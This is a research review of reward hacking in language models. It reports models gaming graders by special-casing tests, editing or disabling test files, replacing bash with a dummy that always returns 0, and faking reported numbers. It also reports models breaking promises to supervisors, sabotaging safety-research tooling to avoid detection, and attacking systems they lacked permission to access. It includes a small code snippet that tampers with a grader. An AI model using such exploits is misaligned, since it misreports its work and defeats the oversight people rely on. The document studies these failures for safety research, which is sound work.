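### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe "calculator hacking", a behaviour that appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists this among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

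Williams and colleagues classify it as a new form of reward hacking, which implies that training rewarded it. But they don't identify the reward or show training attempts that earned it, and neither does OpenAI in the card. This is weaker evidence about the cause than Anthropic's account of Sonnet 3.7.

The setting still suggests that the model learned this behaviour in training. An ordinary chat has no test to pass, and a user who needs a sum gains nothing when the model pretends to search. Discovery during the chat is therefore a poor explanation. The model may have used the browser for arithmetic because it was convenient, but that wouldn't explain why it pretended to search.

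The behaviour persisted in later models. OpenAI's automated graders found it in about 11 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 responses in ChatGPT and 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses. Williams and colleagues had predicted fewer than 2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, based on having it write the next reply in real conversations with GPT-5.2. Anthropic used a similar method when it had two versions of Mythos Preview continue the same transcripts.

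Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live service. Without those differences, their largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Replaying conversations can thus miss most instances of a behaviour that depends on tools. Comparisons of a model before and after training can miss them too if they rely on replays.

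### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a much fuller account of a mostly harmless habit, explaining why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

The first clue was a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The personality's prompt asked for playful language, so the prompt alone could have explained part of the difference.

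OpenAI compared RL outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that mentioned neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these creatures higher. This comparison is more direct evidence of what training rewarded than the Qwen team's pooled pass rates.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of creatures grew by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training. This is plausible, but another reward for playful language could have raised both rates.

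The habit could also spread through fine-tuning. Developers reuse some of their models' outputs as examples for later training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. Test exploits could spread in the same way. A model might learn special-casing from an earlier model's successful attempts even if its own RL never rewarded it.

Mentions of goblins are easier to trace to training than test exploits are, because a model wouldn't discover them as a way to score highly by reading a task's files. They can also appear in almost any conversation, whereas an exploit works only where there is a loophole. The goblin case makes it more believable that rewarded behaviour can spread beyond its original setting, but it can't show how readily test cheating spreads.

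### What would prove the cause

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to repeat the training without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model special-cases 20% of a fixed set of hard tasks. Its developer repeats the RL run from the pre-RL checkpoint without the suspect environments, and the rate falls to 5%. In a control run that instead removes the same number of other environments, the rate is 19%. The suspect environments would then explain most of the special-casing, and the remaining 5% would need another explanation.

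The developer would have to repeat each version several times, because chance affects when a model first finds an exploit. A negative result would also be hard to interpret. If a model can learn special-casing from either of two groups of environments, removing only one group may not change how often the model does it.

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers also try to estimate which training examples influenced a behaviour. Many methods use gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that these methods work poorly on large models because each example's effect is spread thinly over a huge number of weights. It proposes tracing the behaviour through the model's internal activity instead. This could help a developer choose which environments to remove, but confirming the choice would still require retraining.

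Neither company reports a controlled retraining test for any of the four cases:

| Case | Cause blamed | Main evidence | Training without the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing in Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reward hacking in RL | The same behaviour in training transcripts | Claude 4 models cheated less, after several changes at once |
| Misbehaviour in Claude Mythos Preview | Particular training data, for some actions | Comparison with the base model; text search | None reported |
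| Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 | Reward hacking, with no reward identified | Behaviour in real conversations | None reported |
| Goblins in OpenAI models | Reward for the Nerdy personality | Comparison of rewards for the same task | OpenAI removed the reward but reports no result |

OpenAI came close to testing the cause when it removed the goblin reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the model still had the habit. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress it. Goblin mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but this doesn't test the cause, because retiring the personality changed the instructions in users' chats, not the model's training.

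The Qwen team's comparison of runs with and without a monitor is closer to the right design, but it tested how to prevent cheating rather than what caused a released model's behaviour. When Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training, it could also have tested the cause by repeating those days with only the suspect environments changed and publishing the rates for both versions.

Outsiders can often confirm that a model behaves as its developer describes. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, saw Claude Sonnet 3.7 change tests and tailor its answers to them. But outsiders can't examine the training attempts or rewards behind that behaviour, and they depend on developers to catch errors in the published figures. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of the impossible tasks when told not to hard-code tests, but later found a mistake and raised the figure to 19%.

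## Models compared before and after reinforcement learning

Retraining a model without the suspect environments is expensive, so researchers more often compare existing versions from before and after RL. They give both versions the same tasks, with the same files, instructions and loopholes. If the later version cheats more, the difference must come from the training in between, because the tasks and the pretraining text were the same for both.

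The training between the "before" and "after" models often includes more than RL. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Mythos Preview with its base model, for example, also covered fine-tuning on examples. The "before" model may also have had some RL. Because earlier RL could have masked or altered the cheating under study, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of reward hacking in small models, uses Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which predate the routine use of RL on tasks with checkable answers.

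### Four pairs of open models

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models in eight settings, including the task with the empty file described earlier. Three of the settings involve coding:

| Setting | What counts as cheating |
|---|---|
| Data entry (coding) | Making up an answer to a task whose file is empty |
| Easy programming problems (coding) | Passing every test, including one with a wrong expected answer |
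| Hard programming problems (coding) | The same |
| Customer service | Withholding the link for rating the service more often from angry customers than from friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant itself more often than one that recommends a replacement for another tool |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Multiple choice, answer revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that, according to the prompt, earns the most points |
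| Multiple choice, choice of action | Choosing misconduct that earns a high reward over proper conduct that doesn't |

In the customer service and email settings, the rate is the difference between two percentages. For example, a model that withholds the link from 30% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones has a rate of 20%.

The pairs were DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers trained the later model in each pair with RL on mixtures that included maths and coding problems. Some also used RL on a broader set of tasks, with another model supplying the reward.

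The later version cheated more in all four pairs. The relative increase ranged from 32% for OLMo to 170%, with DeepSeek second lowest at 56%. Averaged over the models, cheating increased in seven of the eight settings. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

An increase of 301% means the rate roughly quadrupled, but the rise could be from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%. An average of relative increases can also depend heavily on one setting where the earlier models rarely cheated. If cheating rose by 50% in two coding settings and by 800% in the third, the average increase would be 300%.

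The OLMo pair is a weaker test than the others. Its "before" model had already been trained on reasoning text written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, so it may have picked up some of their habits. Both of those models had been through RL and serve as "after" models in the same study. Between the two OLMo versions, the developers also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, so the 32% increase reflects DPO as well as RL. The figure also excludes the data-entry setting, because these OLMo models hadn't learned to use tools.

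### Willingness and ability

RL makes models more capable as well as changing their habits, and a more capable model can carry out more exploits. The rate of cheating is roughly the product of two probabilities:

rate of cheating = chance of finding a workable exploit × chance of using it once found

In a hypothetical example, a model finds a workable exploit in 10% of attempts before RL and in 40% afterwards. Both before and after RL, it uses half of the exploits it finds. Its rate of cheating therefore rises from 5% to 20%, although it is no more likely to use an exploit once it has found one.

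This could explain part of the large increase in the coding settings. In data entry, models from before RL sometimes didn't get far enough to cheat. In the programming problems, a model has to pass the correct tests as well as the wrong one, so a model that is weak at programming may fail to cheat on a hard problem. However, it could copy the expected outputs from the feedback it gets after each attempt.

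Ability is a weaker explanation in the two multiple-choice settings, because the prompt tells the model which option scores highly and choosing it takes no skill. Only one of the eight settings showed no increase in cheating, so cheating increased in at least one of these two.

Longer reasoning may also contribute to the difference between models before and after RL. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six released models at low and high reasoning settings, which changes how long a model reasons but not its weights. All six cheated more at the high setting, though the error bars overlapped for three. The two Claude models, however, cheated at least as often with reasoning switched off as at any other setting. Longer reasoning therefore seems to explain only a small part of the difference.

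Greater ability can also reduce cheating, because a model that can solve a task honestly needs shortcuts less. A comparison that doesn't account for ability could therefore overstate or understate the change in willingness to cheat.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

Comparing two models with similar success rates is more informative. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that all had honest solutions. The models included DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share their architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by RL directly from the base model, so V3 is not an earlier version of R1-Zero.

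| Task family | V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Building a data pipeline | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Finding the cause of a fault in logs | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Speeding up a program | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Rebuilding data from many files | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| All tasks | 0.6% | 13.9% |

In one data task, R1-Zero had to train a small statistical model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions and found that it checked only that a report contained three numbers and that a model file existed. R1-Zero then made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. It discovered this exploit in context, but V3 rarely took the same opportunities.

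The overall difference is large, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.1–2.6% for V3 and 10.0–18.5% for R1-Zero. The breakdown by family is less reliable. Thaman describes a sample with at most 95 scored runs per model in each family, so a single exploit would give a rate of at least about 1.1%. All of V3's family rates are below that, so they can't be simple shares of runs.

Thaman sorts exploits into six types but names only the main ones for each model. V3's main type was leakage (taking answers from files that aren't part of the task). R1-Zero's was "sequence manipulation" (faking and skipping required steps), followed by tampering with the grader. Across all 13 models, sequence manipulation made up 31% of exploits and leakage 24%, although tampering is second in one figure caption, at 19%. V3 cheated so rarely that its main type may be based on one or two runs, so the comparison can't show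 whether RL changed the kind of exploit.

V3 and R1-Zero had similar success rates, 77.8% and 81.2%, which makes a large difference in ability less likely. Such a difference is still possible because a run can count as both a success and an exploit. In one such run, OpenAI's o3 copied the required list of identifiers from a hidden index file.

Harder versions of the tasks, which took more work to solve honestly but left the same loopholes open, provide a better check. On these, V3's exploit rate rose to 3.9%, compared with 22.3% for R1-Zero. V3 could therefore exploit more loopholes than its rate on the standard tasks suggests, so that lower rate was at least partly due to a weaker tendency to exploit them rather than an inability to do so.

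R1-Zero's cheating rate was about 23 times V3's, whereas Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that R1 cheated only 56% more than V3. The two comparisons used different RL-trained models and different tasks. Also, when the starting rate is close to zero, even a small increase produces a large multiple. Neither figure is a general estimate of how much RL increases cheating.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits on the standard tasks, even though their training included RL. Thaman groups them with "production-aligned" models, for which RL is one part of broader safety and helpfulness training. Within each company's range, the models Thaman considers closer to pure RL reasoning cheated more. But these models also differ in age, ability and the safeguards used in training, so the pattern adds little to the comparison of V3 and R1-Zero.

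### Changing what o3 believes about its grader

A count of exploits doesn't show why a model used them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do what they believe their grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. They used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from an RL run of o3 that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

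The researchers wrote fictional memos, articles and other documents in which o3's grader rewards one harmless coding style and users prefer the opposite. For example, the two sides might disagree about how to build a list in Python:

```python
names = [u.name for u in users]    # the style the grader rewards

names = []                         # the style users prefer
for u in users:
    names.append(u.name)
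```

They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often they used a style:

grader gap = rate when the grader rewards the style − rate when users prefer it

If one copy used the one-line style in 70% of its programs and the other in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points. A model that ignored both the grader and users would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap. The documents have to give the grader and users opposing preferences because a model that learns only the grader's preference may assume that users share it. The researchers saw models make this kind of inference in early trials.

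The researchers repeated the procedure with two other styles, and with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law in place of users. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint against users, leadership and the law. The gaps among those three changed much less, so the later checkpoint hadn't simply become more responsive to anything in the documents.

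However, the increase varied between evaluations. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the probability that the gap grew in each one. For a set of programming exercises for agents, that probability was only 60–81%, depending on the opponent. Those exercises are closer to ordinary agent work than most of the other evaluations, many of which present an ethical conflict.

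Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. To get the access it needed for a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. The documents described the grader as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
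|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

During RL, the model became more influenced by the grader's supposed preference, not simply more dishonest. When the documents described honesty as the way to score well, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one did.

This tests motive because it doesn't depend on which exploits a model knows. Every checkpoint can write a loop, and neither way of building a list is an exploit. A model that had only learned to exit test programs early would not be expected to change its coding style when the grader's preference changed. Højmark and colleagues give the similar example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward.

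Ability could still affect the result in another way, because the late checkpoint mentioned the documents more often in its reasoning. The researchers repeated the analysis using only attempts that recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still grew. But this filter kept very little of the early checkpoint's data, at most 1.1% of attempts on each of ten tasks. When the researchers asked the checkpoints directly about the documents, all answered about equally well.

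Simpler measures could have missed the change. In a separate set of tests for reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints both took actions directed at the grader in 39–42% of attempts. The early checkpoint had already been through some RL, so the study has no version of o3 from before RL. It also covers only one training run and does not include the released o3 that METR tested.

### Conflicting results from OLMo 3

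The effect may not hold for other models. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) failed to replicate it with versions of OLMo 3 from before and after RL. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the method needs adjusting.

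Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that OLMo cheated 32% more after training. If the null result is right, that increase could have come from greater ability, from DPO or from narrow habits, without any growth in reward-seeking. The difference between o3 and OLMo could also come from their training. *Physics of RL* predicts more reward-seeking after more varied RL, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about o3's environments to compare them with OLMo's.

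Results also depend on which checkpoints are compared. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) followed OLMo 3 through its training and measured a related trait, the tendency to seek things that are useful for almost any goal, such as resources or continued operation. The share of answers with this trait was 25% after fine-tuning, 38% after DPO and 46% at step 200 of RL. It then fell, ending below 25% in the final model. Comparing only the fine-tuned and final models would have shown a decrease and missed the earlier peak. The rise after DPO also shows that crediting RL with every change after fine-tuning can be misleading.

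If cheating follows a similar course, two companies could run much the same RL and release models that cheat at quite different rates because they stopped training at different points. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave open whether cheating increases smoothly during training or suddenly at certain stages.

### A general disposition or particular tactics

The results outside coding favour a learned disposition over a learned tactic. RL on maths and coding problems is unlikely to have rewarded a model for withholding a rating link from angry customers, so a learned tactic can't easily explain an increase there. But a model that has learned through RL to think harder about what a task rewards could cheat more even if its training environments had no loopholes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell how much of the increase comes from exploits rewarded in training and how much from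 the general style of reasoning that RL teaches.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models whose training had certainly rewarded cheating. Redwood Research had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the test files. The researchers compared each with its original version:

| | gpt-oss-120b, original | gpt-oss-120b, trained to cheat | Kimi K2.5, original | Kimi K2.5, trained to cheat |
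|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average grader gap on short Python tasks | 33 points | 86 points | 2 points | 15 points |
| Edited the test file | 2% | 2% | 0% | 13% |

The second row comes from tests run after the fine-tuning on fictional documents, in the kind of environment where the models had learned to cheat. In these tests, gpt-oss-120b no longer edited test files more than the original model did, but it passed an impossible test in 39% of attempts, compared with 16% for the original, mainly by special-casing. It had lost the rewarded tactic but was still ready to cheat, and its grader gap had grown enormously. Kimi K2.5 still used the rewarded tactic and its gap grew much less, which looks more like a narrow habit.

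This contrast is suggestive, but it rests on two models. The documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to a Kimi model. The researchers also compared the models that learned to cheat only with the original models, not with models trained equally long on the same tasks with secure tests. Additional RL of any kind could therefore explain some of the increase in the grader gap.

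Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, as described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the model's internal activity distinguished easier-to-exploit environments from harder ones, and did so more strongly as training progressed. When Anthropic suppressed the activity associated with graders, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This suggests that RL strengthened a general attention to graders, but such attention can also help a model meet an accurate grader's requirements.

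The evidence for learned tactics is thinner. Cheating increased far more in coding, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that many of the models' training environments were coding tasks. The larger increase would be expected if the models were repeating exploits that had worked in training, but also if they had become better programmers. R1-Zero's tendency to fake steps and tamper could also be learned, but without access to DeepSeek's training attempts, nobody can check whether such exploits ever earned a reward.

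Even if the training data is secret, researchers could test the versions of a model from before and after RL on tasks whose loopholes they had closed. If only the later version kept trying an old exploit that no longer worked, greater skill at finding loopholes would be a poor explanation. They could also describe a working exploit to both versions, so that any remaining difference in how often they used it would depend less on ability. But to show that a model is repeating something training rewarded, researchers need to know what the rewards were. The simplest way is to run the training themselves, as in *Countdown-Code* (2026), which measured cheating in the base model, after fine-tuning and again after RL.

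## Experiments that teach cheating and test it on unseen exploits

Researchers who run the training themselves can hold some types of exploit out of it and test the model on them afterwards. Learning specific tactics wouldn't by itself make a model use the held-out exploits more often, so an increase suggests that the model has become better at finding loopholes or more willing to use them.

Some of these experiments use RL. Others use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written examples rather than rewarding its own attempts.

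### Thirteen exploits taught and thirteen held out

Djinn, a set of about 750 coding problems, gives the clearest separation of skill from readiness. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built 26 types of exploit into the set and describes it in *Investigating reward hacking*. Each type has its own faulty grader, and a secure grader checks whether the code really works.

In the easiest cases, the grader accepts any program that contains a particular comment. In a harder case, the grader works out the right answer from the same data that it has just handed to the model's code, so the code can change the data first. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, this would pass:

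```python
def largest(numbers):
    numbers[:] = [0]     # overwrite the grader's own list
    return 0
```

The grader then looks for the largest number in a list that contains only 0 and accepts the answer. EleutherAI put specifications, logs or error messages in the problem descriptions as hints, so that a model could in principle deduce each exploit.

EleutherAI fine-tuned four models on 371 examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. It tested them both with and without an explicit request to look for exploits. These are the results for two of the models after fine-tuning:

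| Model | Held-out exploits used when asked | Used when not asked | Unasked rate divided by asked rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | about 35% | about 25% | about 0.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B (Alibaba) | about 35% | under 5% | under 0.15 |

A model asked to cheat has little reason to hold back, so how often it cheats when asked roughly measures its ability to find exploits. The two models were about equally good at finding them, so ability can't explain why GPT-OSS 20B cheated more than five times as often as the other model when not asked to.

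Fine-tuning made the GPT-OSS models and Qwen 3 32B better at using held-out exploits when asked to. Without that request, only the GPT-OSS models improved significantly. Qwen 3 32B therefore got better at using the exploits but gained little inclination to use them unasked, so a test without the request would have missed most of what it learned.

The separation isn't perfect, because asking a model to cheat also makes it search harder for exploits. GPT-OSS 20B may cheat unasked because it is willing to use the exploits it notices or because it now searches for them, and either would count as a learned disposition.

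The models may also have already known the held-out exploit types, even though the fine-tuning didn't include them. EleutherAI found that fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request, though there were exceptions. The counts can also include honest programming mistakes. Qwen 3 4B, the smallest model, did well on the exploit type in which the grader has too few tests because its honest code often failed on unusual inputs.

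EleutherAI turned to fine-tuning only after RL had largely failed to teach cheating. It had tried RL on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, varying the feedback, the mix of exploits and the training settings. Cheating increased very slowly or not at all unless the models were prompted to cheat. In one run, the gap between the scores from the faulty and secure graders grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of that gap came from honest but buggy solutions.

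EleutherAI suspects that these models were slow to learn to cheat in RL because Qwen 3 models don't readily carry cheating over from one problem to another. If so, the same loophole in two companies' training environments could have very different effects on their models.

### From an arithmetic game to ordinary programming

*Countdown-Code* tests transfer between two kinds of task, using a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A player given 3, 5 and 20 can reach 35 with 20 + 3 × 5. The model writes its expression in `solution.py`, and `test.py` checks it. Since the model can edit both files, it can cheat by changing the target or making the check always return true. The reward depends only on `test.py`, but the researchers check the arithmetic separately, so they know which passes are cheats.

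The researchers began with about 16,000 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer.

The researchers trained eight other models directly with RL, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the resistant models on o4-mini's solutions before RL. These models rarely cheated when RL began, but several learned to within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated in 96.3% of attempts, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero and some smaller models stayed below 20%.

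The researchers also removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the RL. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, although the loophole was still open. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't reported this kind of controlled retraining for the released models whose behaviour they traced. The experiment also shows that test exploits can spread through fine-tuning on another model's successful attempts, as OpenAI's goblins may have done.

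In a further test, the researchers kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. Cheating rose most slowly with 5% in all three small models. Llama 3.2 3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% with every share, but got there sooner with larger ones. The two Qwen models also had a lower final rate with 5%.

Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheats disabled the check in `test.py`, one of the methods o4-mini had used. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through RL alone, never changed `test.py` and instead replaced the target with a number it could reach. *Countdown-Code* concludes that the examples taught a particular method as well as a propensity to cheat. But the models also differ in size, which may have affected which cheat was easiest for each.

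The researchers then tested three models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. GPT-5-nano judged whether a solution had copied values from the visible tests or returned hard-coded answers. The table gives the share of such solutions among those that passed the visible tests:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After RL on the arithmetic game |
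|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | – | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | – | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 3% | 17% |

During training on the arithmetic game, the models learned to override the check, but on HumanEval they special-cased the tests. *Countdown-Code* interprets this change as evidence that they had learned a disposition to exploit rewards rather than a single technique.

However, the change partly reflects how the researchers counted. They used GPT-5-nano to look for copied test values and hard-coded answers, and a solution that disabled the check might contain neither. The models may therefore have kept disabling the check as well. The increase in special-casing still needs an explanation, because learning to disable a check doesn't teach a model to copy test values.

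The cheating rate is measured only among solutions that pass the visible tests, which could also exaggerate the increase. Suppose a model passes the visible tests on 100 problems and special-cases four of them, a rate of 4%. If RL on arithmetic then makes it worse at programming, so that it passes only ten, the same four cheats give a rate of 40%. The researchers had a good reason to leave out failed solutions, since a model that failed every problem would otherwise appear never to cheat. But they also saw some models abandon correct solutions in the arithmetic game as they came to rely on cheating, so the models may have lost programming skill too.

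As the researchers increased the penalty for cheating during RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. The fine-tuning was the same in each case, so at least part of the transfer probably depended on how much RL rewarded cheating.

### Exploits that models find during RL

Examples of cheating show a model which exploits to use, but in a simpler experiment, Qwen 3 4B had to find one through RL. The grader for its programming problems called a function named `run_tests()`, and the model could replace the tests by defining its own function with that name. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole.

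Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. At sixteen attempts per problem, that works out to about one such attempt for every 70 problems. The model still found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, it passed by cheating in about 79% of attempts on the evaluation problems. In another 14%, it replaced the tests even though its solution was correct.

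A copy trained on the same problems without the loophole cheated about 0% of the time. The information given in the evaluation can't explain this difference, so it must come from what RL had rewarded. Replacing the tests gains nothing when the solution is already correct, which suggests that the model was repeating a tactic out of habit. But because the experiment had only one loophole, it can't show whether the model had also become more likely to use others.

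Discarding the successful cheats from training didn't completely prevent cheating. The model still tried to replace the tests increasingly often, and the rate of actual cheating rose to 0.9%. Attempts that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the training data and could still earn rewards, so a model can learn a tactic partly from attempts that didn't need it.

Yudelson and Ivanov gave GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 a much wider range of exploitable coding environments, without describing any exploits in advance. For one set of tasks, they designed the tests so that no single exploit would work on all of them. The tests had in common only that each ran a command and counted exit code 0 as success.

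Both models found a universal exploit anyway. They replaced `bash`, the program that runs shell commands, with a dummy program that always returned 0. This didn't become the main exploit, although Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have with more training. GPT-OSS 120B mostly overwrote tests or their data, or read the expected answers and returned them, while Kimi K2.5 mostly hard-coded the answers.

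Some exploits suited only one kind of task. For instance, when the models had to write a compression program, they saved the original data in a file and returned a short string in place of the compressed data. The decompression program then read the original from the file.

The models also found two of the three exploits that MacDiarmid and colleagues had described to their model beforehand: exiting early and using an object that compares equal to everything. They also changed the settings of test frameworks to skip every test. RL can therefore lead models to some of the same exploits without special preparation. But the models may have known of these exploits from pretraining, so this doesn't prove they invented them.

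### A toolkit of exploits or a readiness to cheat

After training, Yudelson and Ivanov's models tried to cheat more often on some unfamiliar tests, including *ImpossibleBench* and a task in which a model can cheat at chess against the program Stockfish. Cheating also increased on the non-software parts of one test, although both models still cheated much more on software tasks.

In one held-out task, a model could speed up a calculation by gaining access to more processors than it was allowed. The trained model usually did the long calculations in advance instead and reused the results while the timer ran. Yudelson and Ivanov hadn't expected this exploit, but their list of exploits from training includes working out answers before a timer starts, so the model may have been adapting a tactic it learned in training.

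In other tasks, the models missed loopholes that seemed obvious to the researchers. In a maze task, they could have searched the file system for the reward function and noticed that it was easy to exploit. They seldom looked for it, but they exploited it the few times they found it. They often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped.

Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a varied set of exploits and a slight preference for using them, rather than a general drive to maximise reward. The lack of searching supports this, because a model strongly disposed to look for loopholes should search for them in an unfamiliar task. However, training also slightly penalised long attempts, which may have discouraged searching. The researchers add that nearly all their environments involved software and that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a more general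 drive.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used a monitor to detect cheating during RL. They confined what the model learned from the detected cheats to a separate set of weights, which they removed after training. The method could also prevent cheating that the monitor was unable to detect, which suggests that some exploits share a common basis inside the model.

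If a model learned each exploit separately, removing what it learned from the detected exploits should leave the others intact. But an exploit that a simple monitor misses may be a variant of one it detects. The experiments also used only small models, so they don't yet show that larger models have a general disposition to cheat.

### Describing the exploits in advance

For their November 2025 study of the wider effects of cheating, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic needed a model that cheated. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover exploits in RL without documents or prompts that pointed to them. MacDiarmid and colleagues therefore first trained the model on synthetic documents describing exploits, so that it would use some during RL and be rewarded for them.

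The experiment was designed to make the model use the documented exploits, but not to make it misbehave in other ways. The model also sabotaged code for safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developer's aims. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports, for example, that when the model had to write a tool for detecting misaligned models, it produced a weaker one, probably to avoid detection. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks.

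The wording of the training prompts also mattered. Prompts that strictly prohibited cheating made sabotage and lying more likely, while prompts that allowed cheating reduced this wider misbehaviour. What a model learns from an exploit can therefore depend on whether the prompt prohibited it. When Yudelson and Ivanov added strict prohibitions partway through training, their models briefly cheated less, then returned to cheating as RL continued to reward it. However, the models didn't begin to misbehave in other ways.

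The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment on programming-contest problems with public models, using two sizes each of OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS. It again gave the models information about three exploits before RL, and they learned to cheat consistently. Yudelson and Ivanov report that the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent, reaching only about 4–12% on AISI's overall measure in the highest cases and varying widely between repeated runs.

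AISI also found that a common RL penalty for moving too far from the original model could make a model's written reasoning less faithful. An investigator who relied on that reasoning could then mistake an exploit learned in training for a new discovery, or the reverse.

Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the documents may have contributed to the wider misbehaviour. A model trained on documents that describe many exploits as "reward hacking" may come to treat them as one trait, perhaps that of a malicious character. Their own models were not trained on such documents and showed essentially no wider misbehaviour, but those models also differed from Anthropic's and were trained in different environments.

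Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that, even without RL, training a model on documents about Claude's tendency to cheat could make the model cheat more or less, depending on what the documents claimed. The documents discussed cheating but didn't demonstrate it. Prior knowledge can therefore change a model's inclination to cheat as well as supply it with exploits.

This makes it hard to attribute the results of MacDiarmid and colleagues to RL alone. To separate the two influences, researchers could compare four copies of one model: one trained with both the documents and RL, one with only the documents, one with only RL, and one with neither. If the copy trained with only the documents sabotaged code about as often as the copy trained with both, RL would have added little to the sabotage.

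### Anthropic's Hacker-Opus

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a larger experiment, in which it used RL to train a model the size of its Opus models in 80 production environments that it knew to be exploitable. Anthropic considered this a plausible substitute for a real training run with no serious effort to prevent cheating.

A model that Anthropic called Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training. In simulated security tests, it then broke explicit rules and attacked systems it had no permission to access to get a high score. The checkpoint Anthropic started from never carried out such an attack.

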